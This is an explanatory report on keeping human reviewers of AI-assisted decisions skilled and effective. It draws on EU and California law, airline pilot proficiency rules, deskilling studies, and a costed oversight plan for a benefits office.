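By the same reasoning, a benefits office might not be able to rely on its caseworkers' signatures if the caseworkers nearly always follow the software. But frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that a reviewer has too small a role, since a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with software that is nearly always right. The court based its ruling on how much the lender's decision depended on the score, not on whether the lender's staff could have judged the applicant without it.

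In April 2023, a Dutch appeal court ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the dismissals, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

### Two rules in California

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, at the end of August 2026, by 28 votes to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly. The bill would bar employers from firing or disciplining someone solely on the basis of an AI system's output. If the system was the primary evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision (California State Senate, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, 2026). Employees could also ask for the data behind the decision.

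The bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision on 3 September 2026, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he considered its rules overly broad.

A duty to corroborate requires a manager to find support for a decision before signing it. How much this adds depends on where she looks. If the AI recommends firing a warehouse worker for low productivity, she could reread the productivity figures that the AI used, but these might not show that his scanner was broken. She could learn that by asking his supervisor.

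California's privacy regulator described the reviewer's abilities more precisely in rules it completed in September 2025. From January 2027, they will cover businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. A business can show that it hasn't replaced human judgement if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules don't cover public offices.

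| Rule | What it requires of the person or the system | Does it set a test of ability? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | An overseer with competence, training, authority and support | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement by someone with authority and knowledge, as regulators read it | No, but a regulator or court may examine her role |
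| California SB 947 | A person who reviews and corroborates the decision | No |
| California privacy rules | A reviewer who can interpret the output and change the decision | No |
| US airline rules | A pilot who performs set manoeuvres in a simulator | Yes, at regular intervals |

The World Economic Forum article proposes that oversight rules require "a demonstrated ability to override the system". This requirement could achieve very little if reviewers only had to show that they know how to operate the override. A useful demonstration would include mistakes for them to find, as seeded-error tests do.

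### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Under the standard US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and must have had either a check or an approved simulator session within the past six months. Airlines can use approved alternatives with different intervals. Since 2019, simulator training has had to include flying departures and arrivals by hand and responding to unreliable airspeed readings. Pilots must also have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

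Regulators advise airlines to have pilots fly more of their ordinary flights by hand, but do not require it. In a 2013 safety alert, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that errors in manual handling were increasing and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. The FAA repeated this advice in a 2017 alert and developed it further in a 2022 advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*. The World Economic Forum article compares its proposals to a requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Such a requirement exists for simulator sessions and most take-offs, but airlines may leave the autopilot on for the rest of a flight.

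The best evidence that practice helps comes from comparing pilots who practice different amounts. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. All airline pilots take regular checks, so the checks alone had not kept the long-haul pilots as skilled as the short-haul pilots.

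This study compared existing groups, and pilots who choose long-haul work may differ in other ways. It also tested how precisely they controlled the aircraft, a skill that pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues had mostly kept. Those pilots had more trouble with navigation and recognising failures, and a pilot can fly a smooth approach by hand without practising either.

The advice on manual flying is also hard to evaluate because data are missing. In 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

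In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and slow at San Francisco and struck a seawall, and three passengers died. The crew had misunderstood how the automatic throttle would behave. US investigators recommended that the airline give its pilots more manual flying in training and in regular service.

Skills are easier to test and practise in aviation than in a benefits office. An examiner can measure in metres how far a pilot strays from the correct path, while experts may disagree about whether an applicant qualifies for benefits. A simulator can reproduce an engine failure without hurting anyone. On a clear day with little traffic, a pilot can also practise on a real flight with a colleague beside her who can take over.

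Incentives also differ between aviation and benefits agencies. A pilot who fails a check can't fly passengers until she has passed, and her own life depends on her skill. The regulator makes every airline pay for training, so none can gain an advantage by skipping it. Investigators examine every serious crash, but a disabled person who wrongly loses benefits may never learn that anyone made a mistake.

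### Measures an institution can take

Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve skill and oversight. The table lists the main ones and how much evidence supports them.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Most of the time the AI would save | Tested with AI; people rely on it less, with mixed effects on accuracy |
| Scheduled work without AI | Slower work | Indirect, from pilots and research on forgetting |
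| Rotation and breaks | More staff, more handovers | Mixed; untested as a way to keep skill when using AI |
| Capped caseloads | More reviewers | Long in use in medical laboratories; untested as a remedy for deskilling |
| Protected junior work | Salaries for work the AI could do | Untested |
| Outage drills | Delayed cases | Useful as a test; untested as a way to keep skill |
| Power to stop the system | Delays when a stop was unnecessary | Untested |

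### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to click a button to see it.

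The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation, and they helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this dislike is a difficulty for their own proposals. A company that sells AI software has little reason to include a step its customers will resent.

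Professionals react similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They also considered the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

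In the trial of GPT-4 with 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who worked on the case first scored 82%. The trial was too small to establish whether this difference of three percentage points is real, but it gives no sign that working on the case first improves accuracy.

The value of deciding first depends on both how many errors caseworkers catch and how many correct drafts they spoil. If the method raised the share of errors that the city office's caseworkers catch from 20% to 50%, they would correct 25 of the 50 faulty drafts each month instead of 10. But if they also spoiled 60 correct drafts instead of 30, applicants would receive 15 more wrong decisions a month. The office should therefore try the method on a sample of cases and count both the errors corrected and the correct drafts spoiled.

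The office also can't use this method only for refusals. If caseworkers had to decide first only when the software had drafted a refusal, they would soon realise that being asked to do so meant a refusal. The office would have to use the method for some approvals too.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest less demanding steps. At an important moment, the software could prompt the reviewer to say what evidence would change her mind, or show her alternatives instead of one recommendation. They doubt that better explanations would be enough, because explanations can be wrong and can also anchor the reviewer's judgment. Their paper does not test any of these steps.

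### Work and training without the AI

The simplest way for overseers to keep their skills is to do the underlying task regularly without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The World Economic Forum article recommends that institutions require this practice instead of leaving it to employees. Neither source reports a trial of it.

Research on forgetting gives general support for regular practice. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on how skills decline without practice. People who had not practised for more than a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than just after training, and mental skills declined more than physical ones. Many of these people had only recently learned the task, so experts may forget more slowly.

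Regular unaided work may not be enough to prevent deskilling, since detection fell in the Polish colonoscopy study even though the doctors still did almost half of their procedures without AI. If AI had made them look less carefully, more unaided days might not have corrected this, and they might have needed feedback on what they missed.

Training people to use AI is another approach. Pedersen and colleagues report that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively in endoscopy. Their Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors who had standard training before using the tool. But every doctor had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Researchers could test this by giving the curriculum to a randomly chosen half of a group of endoscopists and comparing the two halves' unaided detection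 rates a year later.

Protecting junior work means giving beginners cases that the AI could handle. A law firm might have each trainee review 200 contracts herself before she sees an AI review. The cost to the firm is the difference between her salary and what clients will pay for her work. No trial has shown how many contracts a trainee needs to review, and the number probably depends on how much feedback she gets.

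Outage drills can reveal that staff have lost a skill, but one day's practice a year won't restore it. EU banks already have to test their continuity plans for critical computer systems every year. But a bank could pass such a test by switching to a backup copy of the same AI system, which wouldn't show whether its staff can work without that system.

### Breaks, caseloads and the power to stop

Some measures don't require reviewers to notice their own fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with AI and work without it. They also recommend that institutions separate reviewers from anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved, and drop targets that reward volume.

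Rotation could both rest people and keep them in practice, but the evidence on rest is mixed. European rules normally limit airport security officers to 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images without a break. In a 2020 experiment by Buser and colleagues, however, officers' performance stayed stable over an hour of screening. Breaks could still make the work less stressful, but they can't prevent errors people make when they are fresh. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

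US medical laboratories have long had capped caseloads. Federal rules forbid a technician to screen more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must have someone re-examine at least 10% of the cases the technician judged normal. A laboratory must set a lower limit for a technician who can't work accurately at that pace.

Capping reviewers' caseloads can be expensive. Suppose the national benefits agency, which makes 100,000 decisions a year, limits reviewers to 24 cases a day so that they can spend 20 minutes on each. At 220 working days a year, it needs about 19 reviewers, compared with fewer than two if each handled 300 cases a day. If a reviewer costs 50,000 euros a year, the cap adds about 870,000 euros a year to costs. If it raises the detection rate from 30% to 70%, it stops 800 more errors a year, at about 1,090 euros each. That is too much to pay to prevent an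 error that costs 500 euros, but it would be worth paying if each error would have left someone without an income for months.

The AI Act requires that people have the power to stop a system, and this power also depends on skill. If staff can't decide cases without the software, their manager can't stop it without closing the office. She will want to be very sure that the software is wrong before she does that, and it may keep making the same mistake in the meantime.

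### A plan for one benefits office

The city office has ten experienced caseworkers and two newcomers who have never written a decision. The following plan combines several of these measures. No office has tested it, and most of its numbers are choices that a real office would need to adjust.

| Task | Who does it | How often without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying names and addresses into forms | The software | Never |
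| Phoning doctors about conflicting reports | Caseworkers | Whenever reports conflict |
| Deciding cases and writing the reasons | Experienced caseworkers | Two days a month each |
| Deciding cases and writing the reasons | Newcomers, with a mentor | Three days a week for six months |

The office closes about 1,000 cases a month, or roughly four per caseworker per day, so it doesn't need a cap on caseloads. It picks the unaided cases at random, because caseworkers who could choose would probably avoid the hard ones.

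The software still drafts a decision in each of these cases, but the caseworker can't open the draft until she has recorded her own decision. This protects applicants from her mistakes while she relearns the work. If the two decisions differ, an experienced person from the appeals office settles the case and tells her why. At the office's normal pace, the experienced caseworkers would decide about 80 cases a month this way. If they got 10% wrong, the software got 5% wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree with it in about 11 cases. Settling those at an hour each would take less than two working days.

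The larger loss is time. If caseworkers who are out of practice worked at half their usual speed, the experienced ones would close 40 fewer cases a month and the newcomers 48 fewer. The office would need about one more caseworker until everyone got faster.

The office agrees in advance on which results will lead it to change the plan. Some of these results come from its yearly test of 20 closed files per person, its seeded errors, and its drill with the system off.

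| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| The office's score on the unaided test falls by more than eight percentage points | Experienced caseworkers do four unaided days a month instead of two |
| A caseworker gets 12 or fewer of her 20 test files right | She takes a second test, and works with a mentor if she scores as low again |
| Caseworkers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors over three months | They decide first in every case with conflicting medical reports |
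| Caseworkers spoil more correct drafts than they repair | A colleague has to agree before anyone changes a draft |
| The office closes fewer than 25 cases in the drill, half its usual number | It repeats the drill within three months, after more unaided work |
| Two caseworkers report the same kind of error within a week | The supervisor suspends drafts of that kind and has someone recheck recent ones |

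A single low score should lead only to another test, because 20 files are too few to judge a person. A caseworker who normally gets 80% of such files right has about a 3% chance of getting 12 or fewer right through bad luck. If twelve caseworkers like her take the test, there is about a one in three chance that at least one scores that low.

Two of the changes would take effect immediately. The office's caseworkers catch only 20% of errors, and each month they fix ten faulty drafts but introduce errors into 30 correct ones. Requiring a colleague to agree to edits may prevent some of the bad ones, but it could also discourage good ones, so the office should check after three months whether caseworkers are making fewer of both.

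Someone outside the office should receive the results, since a manager responsible for closing cases has a reason to postpone extra practice. Individual scores should not affect pay or promotion. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers can turn into surveillance, and that people learn to meet a target without doing the job better.

Experienced staff could also go down to one unaided day a month if test scores hold steady for two years and caseworkers catch at least 80% of seeded errors. If the next test shows a drop of more than eight percentage points, they would go back to two.
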